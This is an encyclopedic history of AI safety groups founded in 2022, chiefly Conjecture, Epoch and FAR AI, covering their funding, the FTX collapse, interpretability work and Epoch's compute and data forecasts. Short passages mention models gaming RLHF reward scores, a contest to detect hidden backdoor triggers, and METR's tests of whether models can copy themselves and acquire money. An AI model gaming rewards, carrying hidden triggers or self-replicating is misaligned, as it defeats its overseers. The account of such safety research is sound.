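# Conjecture, Epoch, FAR AI and the other AI safety organizations founded in 2022

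## AI safety in 2022 and the groups that entered it

Conjecture, Epoch and FAR AI entered the field of AI safety in 2022. Conjecture was a London company that did alignment research funded by venture capital. Epoch was a research group that measured and forecast AI progress. FAR AI, originally called the Fund for Alignment Research, was a nonprofit that supplied engineers to safety researchers. A few smaller groups started at about the same time. The field was small and relied largely on a few rich donors, one of whom lost his fortune that year.

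AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. AI alignment is the part of that work that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is a research problem because developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing their behavior line by line, and the resulting behavior can differ from what the developers intended. Many founders of the new groups worried most about future systems so capable that such a difference could lead to human extinction.

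In 2022 much AI safety research concerned large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best known. A good text predictor will continue a scam as fluently as a helpful answer, so developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those choices so that it can score any output. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Because the scores are only estimates of human preference, the model may learn to produce outputs that score well but that nobody would want on reflection.

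### Who already worked on the problem

The people with the best access to large language models worked for the companies that built them. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a small safety team. Rough estimates for 2023 are 5 to 20 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. Outside the companies, Redwood Research in Berkeley ran alignment experiments on language models, and the Alignment Research Center, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded in 2021, worked mostly on theory. Universities had a handful of groups, including Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge.

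In August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published a survey of technical alignment groups that described what each was doing and why. They first left out FAR, which had been announced less than two months earlier, but added it after Adam Gleave, one of its founders, wrote a summary for them. Gleave thought that only a small range of research programs had teams of any size, mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback and interpretability (research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute). Individuals or teams of two or three worked on everything else, and he believed that some of their ideas were worth more staff. Gleave was promoting FAR, but he also gave a fair account of why someone might want to start an organization that year.

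### Why new groups formed

One reason AI safety attracted more people in 2022 was that the models had become good enough to experiment on. *State of AI Report 2022*, a yearly review of the industry, gave safety its own section for the first time and described the field as small but growing (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022). One of its examples came from New York University, where researchers had people write comments on GPT-3's summaries in ordinary language and trained the model directly on the comments. Training on 100 such samples reportedly brought it to human level on that task. A doctoral student could run an experiment of that size. Training a leading model from scratch was still beyond nearly everyone, and the report stressed that access to chips and large training budgets shaped who could run the leading experiments. Conjecture's founders were unusual in that most came from EleutherAI,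 a volunteer collective that had trained and released its own large language models. Conjecture (2022) planned to use that experience to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier".

Hiring was another obstacle. The founders of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) had noticed that professors and independent researchers with promising ideas often wanted collaborators but had no way to employ them. Meanwhile, many capable people wanted to work on safety but had no entry-level jobs to apply for. FAR set out to be a shared organization that could in principle solve both problems.

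A new group also needs a legal entity that can receive donations, sign contracts and run a payroll. A project can avoid the delay of setting up its own charity through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity holds the project's money and does its administration. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, sponsored Epoch, which later called its sponsor's operations team a core part of its success. The practice was common, and many entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists name both the project and the charity that received the money. The money for AI Impacts, a forecasting project, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations.

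### The donors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder. The foundation mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Alexander Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, put its 2022 grants at over $650 million, up from roughly $400 million the year before. Most of this was unrelated to AI. About 70% of the foundation's giving up to then had gone to global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animals, and the rest to what it calls longtermism, the attempt to improve the far future, chiefly by preventing catastrophes. Its AI safety grants were part of its longtermist giving.

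The Survival and Flourishing Fund was much smaller. It distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts its spending on AI safety in 2022 at about $7 million. Under its unusual procedure, a handful of recommenders each specify how much good an additional dollar would do for each applicant at each level of funding. Tallinn similarly specifies how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of splitting the money among them, the recommenders argue and revise their figures, and Tallinn makes the last adjustments. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), the system tends to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This helps new groups with no track record, as does the fund's practice of paying some applicants early.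 In the first half of 2022, FAR, then called the Language Model Safety Fund, received $340,000 of its $582,000 before the round had finished.

The newcomer among the donors was the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for most of it, with large contributions from three colleagues. When it launched in late February, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year, and said that in principle it could deploy up to $1 billion. The newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) reckoned that the plan would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and from which AI safety drew many of its donors and recruits.)

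The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by the middle of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its most unusual method was regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved the grants they proposed within 72 hours. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of the grants, 60 of them made through regrantors, and about $20 million, or roughly 15% of the total money. A few of these grants were large, such as $5 million to the nonprofit Ought for a research assistant built on language models. Many more were small sums that let a student or a career changer spend some months on AI safety.

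The dates suggest that the year's new organizations did not start because of Bankman-Fried's fund. FAR had its first grant in October 2021, Conjecture's founders were already at work when the fund opened, and Epoch started on money from Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried did invest in Conjecture, as one of several backers. The fund's open call did not bring in many founders from outside either. It drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and funded 69 of them. The fund's staff had hoped that technology entrepreneurs would apply, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working on these problems or already in effective altruism. The fund probably had a larger effect on expectations, since anyone who started a safety group in the spring of 2022 could assume that another large funder like Open Philanthropy would be there when the first grant ran out.

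In October, Benaich and Hogarth forecast that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into dedicated alignment organizations within a year. FTX failed one month later. The staff of its Future Fund resigned on November 10 in an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), which said the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

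Open Philanthropy could not simply make up the loss. Its available assets had fallen by almost half over 2022 because of the decline in the stock market, according to Berger. It opened a program for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. Its other grants that autumn suggest that the established groups were never in much danger. In November, Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center and $5.16 million to the new Center for AI Safety. Tallinn's second round of the year, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) had estimated at about $8 million, also went ahead. The awards listed in the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) included $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center and $524,000 for FAR.

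In 2023 Tallinn's fund raised its spending on AI safety to about $30 million, and Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million. The field had still lost the growth it expected, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all longtermist causes, and depended more on the donors who were left. The donor base had been narrow even before that loss. In 2022 all three of the field's big donors backed the same small project, AI Impacts, which won $365,000 from Open Philanthropy, up to $250,000 from the Future Fund and $546,000 from Tallinn.

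### The three main organizations

Conjecture, Epoch and FAR AI announced themselves within three months of one another, but their starting dates are less clear. Conjecture announced itself on April 8, 2022. Outside accounts date its founding to late 2021, with a staff of four, while the company's anniversary post of February 2024 marked two years since the team moved into a coworking space in London. Epoch dates itself to April 2022, although earlier that year its members had published a study of the computing power behind more than 100 AI models. It went public on June 23, according to the EA Forum's *Epoch AI* entry. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* (Gleave, 2022) announced FAR on July 6.

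FAR's founding is the hardest to date because the organization changed its name. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $425,800 to the Fund for Alignment Research so that Ethan Perez, another of its founders, could hire four engineers. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give, lists a grant of the same size and purpose under the name Language Model Safety Fund. A later Open Philanthropy grant record dates this support to October 2021, about nine months before the project had a public name.

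| Organization | Start | Announcement | Legal form | First funder | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Late 2021 or early 2022 | April 8, 2022 | For-profit company | Venture investors | To scale up alignment research |
| Epoch | April 2022 | June 23, 2022 | Project under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy | To clarify when and how transformative AI will arrive |
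| FAR AI | October 2021 (first known grant) | July 6, 2022 | Nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | To speed up the work of safety researchers by giving them a technical team |

Epoch's statement of purpose defines transformative AI as AI whose effect on society would match that of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* presents the timing of such systems as something that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers all need to know before they can choose a strategy. Epoch did not work on alignment, while Conjecture and FAR did. Conjecture and FAR differed mainly in who chose the research. Conjecture had its own agenda, while FAR began by serving other people's, primarily those of its four founders.

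The groups' legal forms followed from their purposes. Conjecture's founders argued that a company selling products could raise investment quickly, and they kept complete control of it. Epoch, a forecasting group, and FAR, which provided engineers for free, had little to sell, so they relied on grants.

### Smaller entrants

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, was soon better funded than either Epoch or FAR. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes the nonprofit's mission as reducing catastrophic and existential risks from AI through technical research and field-building (recruiting and training new researchers). The center's first projects leaned toward field-building. It ran ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, with a Future Fund grant of up to $490,000, and then a fellowship that brought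 philosophers into AI safety.

Early in the center's history, one donor also stepped in where another had failed. The Future Fund had set aside $50,000 in prizes for a contest at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, in which entrants tried to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behavior under hidden conditions. In February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy granted the center $1,433,000. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* mostly describes the fellowship, but the grant also covered prizes for safety competitions at the same conference, quite possibly the ones that FTX had left unpaid. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the center another $1,866,559 in what it called an exit grant. The center was still active in late 2026.

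The evaluator METR began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which was founded in 2021, and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023. The team aimed to find out whether a model could do dangerous things, such as acquire money and copy itself to new computers without human help. Its first widely known work was testing early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for such abilities, which it described in March 2023. METR was still testing the leading companies' models in late 2026.

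## Conjecture's company model and its first year of research

Of the three main organizations, only Conjecture took money from investors. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had helped start the collective EleutherAI in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3. EleutherAI's latest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had come out in February 2022. The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, had run a software company of more than 30 people that worked on the cryptocurrency Tezos.

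*Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) dates the company to March 2022, when it had three founders and five employees. Accounts that put its founding in late 2021 probably count the preparations. Leahy said in April 2022 that the company had been in the making for close to a year, during *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, a public question session hosted by Adam Shimi (2022).

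### Why a company

Ethan Perez, one of FAR's founders, asked Leahy in that session why a safety group needed products when donors such as FTX had so much money to give. Perez pointed out that products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that profitable ones can intensify the race between AI companies.

Leahy replied that he had wanted an investment of at least $10 million to start quickly. He said donors were good at making small and medium-sized grants, but they rarely gave that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas, and they attached more conditions than the venture capitalists he had met. The FTX fund had not existed when he started looking. He hoped Conjecture could, within five years, use a billion dollars to set up many small teams, each trying a different approach to alignment. He also said he would change the strategy if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered $200 million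 a year for alignment work.

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022. Its backers included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe. Conjecture's founders had not decided what to sell. Leahy thought existing language models had far more commercial uses than anyone had exploited, so Conjecture could sell software built on its own models without making them stronger than the leading ones. A largely separate team would build the products, leaving the researchers free to work on alignment.

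Conjecture's founders kept a supermajority of the voting shares, and Leahy held the only seat on the board, with a vote that would count triple if the board ever grew. In the discussion under its launch announcement, Conjecture said the founders meant to keep control indefinitely, even if the company went public. They wanted to be able to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflicted.

This protected the mission from the investors but not from the founders. One reader asked what would keep Conjecture acting in humanity's interest if it were the first to build an extremely powerful AI. Leahy answered that people have no reliable way to guarantee such a thing to one another, and that he could only point to his past behavior and pledge to stay in charge.

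### Secrecy by default

The founders also decided to keep their research private unless they had a reason to publish it. They were worried about infohazards, which are true information that could do harm if it spread, and mostly about ideas that would make AI systems more capable. A researcher who gets a model to do what its users want may also have found a way to build a stronger product. Leahy thought his team was almost certain to come across such ideas.

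He had found them hard to handle at EleutherAI, where volunteers worked in the open. He argued that a group can still release a result it has kept private, but can't undo a release.

Conjecture published its internal policy in July 2022. The policy classed projects as secret, private or public and limited what employees could tell outsiders and each other. As chief executive, Leahy was the coordinator and had access to everything.

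Secrecy made the company's reasoning hard to check. In the April session, a reader asked whether interpretability tools developed for current models would still work on more general systems. Leahy said they would, but he wanted an internal review before explaining why, because the explanation might be infohazardous. Another reader later asked whether the review had happened and got no reply.

Conjecture had hoped other groups would adopt similar rules. By November 2022 none had done so publicly, and Leahy and his colleagues knew of only one that had privately. Orthogonal, a small research group, later cited the policy as a "sensible precedent" in its launch announcement, *Orthogonal: a new agent foundations alignment organization*.

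### Polytopes

Many neurons in a network seem to stand for more than one thing, which makes interpretability much harder. A well-known neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In Conjecture's first large research project, lead researchers Black and Lee Sharkey looked for a cleaner unit of analysis than the neuron.

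Their starting point was the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Imagine a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two ReLU neurons. The first computes $\max(0, x)$, the second computes $\max(0, y)$, and the network outputs three times the first plus twice the second. There are four cases:

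- If $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the output is $3x + 2y$.
- If only $x$ is positive, the output is $3x$.
- If only $y$ is positive, the output is $2y$.
- If neither is positive, the output is 0.

So the two neurons cut the plane of possible inputs into four regions, and inside each region the whole network is one linear formula. On a two-dimensional input, two such neurons can produce at most four regions, and ten in a single layer can produce up to 56. A real network, with thousands of inputs and many layers, has far too many regions to list. Mathematicians call flat-sided regions like these polytopes. The set of neurons that are on determines which polytope an input falls in.

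Most interpretability researchers who had given up on single neurons were studying directions instead. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and researchers usually assume it keeps its meaning as the pattern gets stronger or weaker. The Conjecture team pointed out that the meaning can change if the pattern gets strong enough to switch some later neurons on or off, because the network then crosses into a different polytope and applies a different formula. They therefore expected polytopes to match meanings better than directions do.

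They tested this on image classifiers and language models. Groups of neighboring polytopes tended to have a single meaning even where a neuron or direction had several. Polytope boundaries were also denser between inputs of different kinds than between inputs of the same kind.

This is decent evidence that polytopes carry information about meaning, but weaker evidence that they are the right unit. There are so many polytopes that the researchers had to group similar ones, and grouping similar activations might give fairly clean clusters anyway. Leahy and his co-authors judged the work more harshly in November, writing that its practical usefulness was negligible because it did not let anyone do anything new with a network.

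### Sparse autoencoders

In December 2022 Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted a short interim report that turned out to matter much more. It built on superposition, an idea that Anthropic had studied earlier that year. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. This works reasonably well as long as only a few concepts are active at once, but it means that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

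The three researchers tried to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns from the activations of the first. Suppose $x$ is the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder turns it into a new and usually longer list, $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and then tries to rebuild the original as $\hat{x} = Dc$. Each column of $D$ is a direction that might correspond to a concept, and each number in $c$ gives the strength of one such direction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make this loss as small as possible:

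$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the numbers in $c$, so the autoencoder does best when it represents each set of activations with only a few directions. The researchers choose $\alpha$. If it is too small, the autoencoder can use any combination of directions that rebuilds the data, and if it is too large, the autoencoder starts to miss real concepts.

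Nobody knows the true concepts inside a real network, so the team first made artificial data with known ones. They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each example by adding up a few of them. After training the autoencoder, they measured how closely each true direction matched the nearest learned one. With a suitable $\alpha$ and a long enough list $c$, the autoencoder recovered almost all of them. Other sets of directions might have scored just as well on the loss, so success was not guaranteed. But the artificial data fitted the method's assumptions perfectly, and the team's first try on a small language model was inconclusive.

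Other researchers soon extended the method. In September 2023 a group that included Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs used it to find understandable features in small open language models, and Anthropic published similar results on a one-layer model a few weeks later. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large set of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

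In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), Millidge counts having "helped start the SAE [sparse autoencoder] boom" among his achievements. The order of publication supports his claim, although the underlying idea of sparse coding dates from the 1990s and Anthropic's researchers had already suggested using it against superposition. The boom later cooled, and in 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on the method after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests.

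### Simulators and Refine

Conjecture's most popular piece of writing in 2022 was "Simulators", an essay without experiments on how to think of a model like GPT-3, which two employees published under the shared pseudonym janus. Janus suggested that a text predictor is more like a set of physical laws, which can produce many different things without being any of them, than like the agent with its own goals that many people in AI safety imagined a future AI to be. The model continues a scam email as a scammer would and a medical textbook as a doctor would. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. It follows that a dishonest answer may reflect the character that the prompt called up more than any aim of the model. Many newcomers found this helpful, but Leahy and his colleagues admitted that more experienced researchers mostly did not, and that the team had put months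 of work into what was essentially one post.

Shimi ran Refine, an attempt to produce new researchers with their own ideas. He said in the April session that he would look for resourceful people interested in neglected kinds of evidence, and that previous experience in alignment could be a drawback if it made someone too attached to existing ways of thinking. Participants could work on anything that might be useful to the field. Five people took part in the pilot. Most said the main benefit was getting to know the field and understanding better why alignment is hard, which is what an ordinary training program offers. None came up with the radically different research agenda Shimi had hoped for, and Conjecture did not plan a second round.

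### The self-assessment and the change of direction

On November 23, 2022, less than two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Leahy and colleagues published their review of the first eight months. They wrote that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". That was a high standard for a new group, since they were asking whether they had reduced the chance of a catastrophe. They also wrote that researchers had spent too long polishing a few large projects, partly to impress donors, and that senior staff had lost months to fundraising. This is a little surprising given what Leahy had said in April about the advantages of venture capital. He and his colleagues thought they should have gone to venture investors more and started on products sooner.

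The company switched to much shorter research projects and decided to publish rougher work. The interpretability team reported that it had learned more in the past two months than in the previous six. The sparse autoencoder report came out three weeks later, so the new approach may have worked, at least in interpretability.

Conjecture also set up a product arm called Lemma Labs. In a comment on the review, Ben Pace, who ran offices for safety researchers in Berkeley, said the team had been more competent than he expected but that selling products might be "the beginning of the end". He thought the company could need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that its alignment work would suffer in the meantime. The first product, an automatic transcription service called Verbalize, came out in early 2023 and had several established competitors.

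In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new main research direction, cognitive emulation. According to the company's summary on Longterm Wiki, it aimed to build "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people can know in advance, as a step toward a full solution to alignment. Conjecture later explained that it would break a task into small steps like the ones a human would take and train models to carry them out. A person could then follow the reasoning and see where it went wrong, which is not possible when one large network produces the answer in a way nobody understands.

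The obvious difficulty is that language models, which are themselves hard to understand, would still carry out the steps. A system limited to humanlike steps might also be weaker or more expensive than an unrestricted one, so the plan relied on governments to stop competitors from building unrestricted systems. Outside researchers asked for a concrete research path but did not get one, partly because of the infohazard policy. Several interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change.

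### The critique of June 2023

The best-known criticism of Conjecture came from two anonymous writers, one of them a technical safety researcher, in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Conjecture*. They thought the company's public research, taken together, would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper, and that its posts mixed guesses with findings and used selected examples as evidence. They also thought Conjecture had grown much too fast, to at least 22 people on about $10 million, before finding a research direction worth expanding.

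The critics objected to Leahy's power because, under the company's infohazard policy, only he could see all of its work, and employees might not know enough to judge whether the company was making AI more dangerous. Leahy or a majority of the owners could also overturn the policy, since it was internal. The critics suggested that control pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain size.

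The critique also contained allegations from unnamed sources that Leahy had described Conjecture to investors as much more focused on products than he had told safety donors, and that the company had exaggerated its standing in the field when talking to government officials. The critics gave no details, saying that their sources had asked for confidentiality. A commenter who had talked to current and former employees had heard instead that Leahy was very direct with investors about his concern with extinction, but readers could not check either account.

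Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They said most of it came from confidential discussions with FTX regrantors in August 2022, while the critics said more than 90% rested on public information and their own impressions. The two sides did not disagree much about research quality, since the leaders repeated that their output had been weak. The leaders thought the real dispute was about strategy. Conjecture wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and objected to the support effective altruists had given OpenAI and Anthropic.

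The best defense of Conjecture's research came from a commenter who did not work there. Some research programs expect most of their projects to fail and hope that one success will make up for the rest, and the commenter argued that judging such programs on their early results would push everyone toward safe, incremental work. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked how donors could decide whom to fund without looking at results, since any group can say that its successes are still to come. The critics added that the Alignment Research Center's theory team, which the commenter had used as a comparison, had three people.

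Shah's objection seems right as a rule for donors, but the defense was right about one important case, the work on sparse autoencoders. The commenter had mentioned that this work was already changing what some independent researchers worked on. The critics named the sparse autoencoder report in their overview but based their detailed assessment on polytopes, "Simulators" and the infohazard policy. Within a year Anthropic was building on the same method. The report's lead author had left Conjecture by then, so the company gained little from its biggest success.

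### The end of the company

In early 2024 Conjecture was still fully committed to cognitive emulation, but Leahy was spending more of his time on politics. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That October he warned that the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit might fail to deal with the risks, and he took part in it the next month. His political work was a large change from early 2022, when Conjecture's founders had doubted that AI developers could coordinate.

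In March 2026, Leahy announced in a post called "Conjecture: A Retrospective" that the company was ending. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his public statements, he said it had ended after a pivot to products. He then became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which lobbies governments to prevent the development of superintelligence.

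## How Epoch measured and forecast AI progress

Epoch grew out of a data collection project. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, and several collaborators elsewhere were listing important machine learning models and recording each one's size, training data and computing power. Six of them published a study of the models' computing power in February 2022. In April the same six and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, founded Epoch, with Sevilla as director. By early 2023 it had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*.

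Epoch's founders wanted to help people whose plans depend on when transformative AI arrives. A donor who expects it within ten years, for example, has little reason to fund research that needs thirty. In 2020, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model. Her estimate depended on how fast chips were getting cheaper, how fast algorithms were improving and how much developers would spend. Epoch set out to measure these things.

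### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. More of it generally makes a model more capable, and it is much easier to count than good ideas. Some developers publish this figure. For other models, Epoch estimated it with two methods, which it explained in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

One method counts the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is about six per parameter per token. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the compute is

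$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

OpenAI's own figure is nearly identical.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilization in large training runs is usually about 30% to 50%. For example, OpenAI reported that training Image GPT took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 can do at most $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization, this comes to about $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

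The team preferred to count operations, since utilization is often a guess. When it applied both methods to the same few models, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. That error is small compared with the differences in compute between models in this field. GPT-3 took almost 40 times as much compute as Image GPT, though OpenAI announced them within a month of each other.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, sorts compute estimates by how far off they could be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within about 31, each with 90% probability. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For some models Epoch has to work backward from benchmark scores, and it warns users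 to exclude those estimates when studying how compute affects the scores. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch asked researchers to publish their figures routinely, but the companies with the largest models have mostly become more secretive.

### The growth of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the compute of 123 models from 1952 to 2022. This was the February study that predates Epoch. They plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and measured the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A slope of $g$ gives a doubling time of

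$$T = \frac{\log_{10} 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.301}{g} \text{ years}$$

Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year means a doubling about every 18 months, and 0.6 means a doubling every 6 months, or fourfold growth each year.

Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, as deep learning became popular, compute doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015, a group of models appeared that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Compute within this group seemed to double only every 10 months.

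In 2018 OpenAI researchers had found, from data on 15 models, that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. In a five-year forecast, that rate multiplies compute by about 200,000, while a doubling every 6 months multiplies it by about 1,000.

The results depend on which models are included. The team looked for "milestone" models that had advanced the state of the art and were notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Recent models have had little time to collect citations, so the team used its own judgment for those from 2020 onward. It also picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched its selection. Sevilla and his co-authors disclosed this and warned that the ten-month figure might be noise, since it came from fewer than 20 models.

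This caution was justified. Epoch AI later found that the compute used to train frontier models, the most advanced of their time, had grown four- to fivefold each year since 2018, doubling every five or six months. The main trend in the 2022 paper has held up well, but the apparent slowdown among the largest models has not. Anyone who relied on the slowdown would have expected compute to grow about 12-fold in three years, but it grew at least 64-fold.

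### Chips and spending

Training compute can grow because chips get cheaper or because developers spend more. Epoch's Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied the price of computing on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, with data on 470 of them released between 2006 and 2021. They found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. Cotra had assumed the same rate, which was much slower than the 25-fold improvement every five years that Nvidia's chief executive had talked about. The GPUs common in machine learning research improved a little faster, doubling every 2.1 years, but that may only mean that researchers had started buying better ones.

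Epoch AI now gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for the period since 2023. This figure is not quite comparable with the older one, because it weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Compute had been growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year across all the models, while chips were improving by only about 0.12, so most of the growth must have come from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of the final training runs of 124 models, assuming that developers used 35% of their chips' peak speed and replaced the chips every two years. Costs had roughly tripled each year, growing by 0.49 orders of magnitude. For large-scale models, they had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The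 report's best guess was that the most expensive run would cost about $380 million in 2025 and that the cost would keep growing at the slower rate, passing $233 billion, or 1% of US economic output in 2021, around 2040.

The slower rate turned out to be much too low. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth of about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year for the largest models. At that rate, the same $380 million would grow to $233 billion by about 2031, nine years sooner. The difference shows how unreliable a long-range forecast is when the growth rate is uncertain. The original report warned readers about its extrapolations, and nine days after publication Epoch removed them from the charts so that nobody would mistake them for reliable predictions.

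### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. OpenAI researchers had earlier found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the model that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that this method's results could differ by a factor of about ten, depending on which accuracy one picks as the target.

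They instead fitted one formula to all the models in their dataset. In it, accuracy depends on effective data and effective compute, and effective compute grows with both actual compute and the passage of time:

$$\text{effective compute} = 0.889 + 0.159 \times (\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \times \ln(\text{compute})$$

One year of new ideas adds 0.159. To get the same gain from hardware alone, a developer would have to multiply actual compute by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or about 2.8. These central estimates imply that compute requirements halve about every eight months, close to the paper's headline figure of nine.

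The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, which means better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 8 each year. Better algorithms contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as more compute did, and that finding is probably more useful than the exact rate. Epoch's later paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a similar rate.

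### When the text runs out

Epoch's most widely reported forecast was about training data. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text in the world. They focused on high-quality text, meaning text that had passed a filter such as an editor, peer review or readers' votes on a website, and estimated that 4.6 to 17 trillion words of it existed. The largest training dataset had about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes were doubling every 16 months, while the supply of high-quality text grew by only 4% or 5% a year. Developers were thus between one and three doublings away from using all of it. The median forecast was that this would happen in 2024, and they thought it almost certain before 2027. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

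The forecast assumed that past trends would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. Epoch AI called these assumptions "unrealistic" in its summary, but that caveat got less attention than the date.

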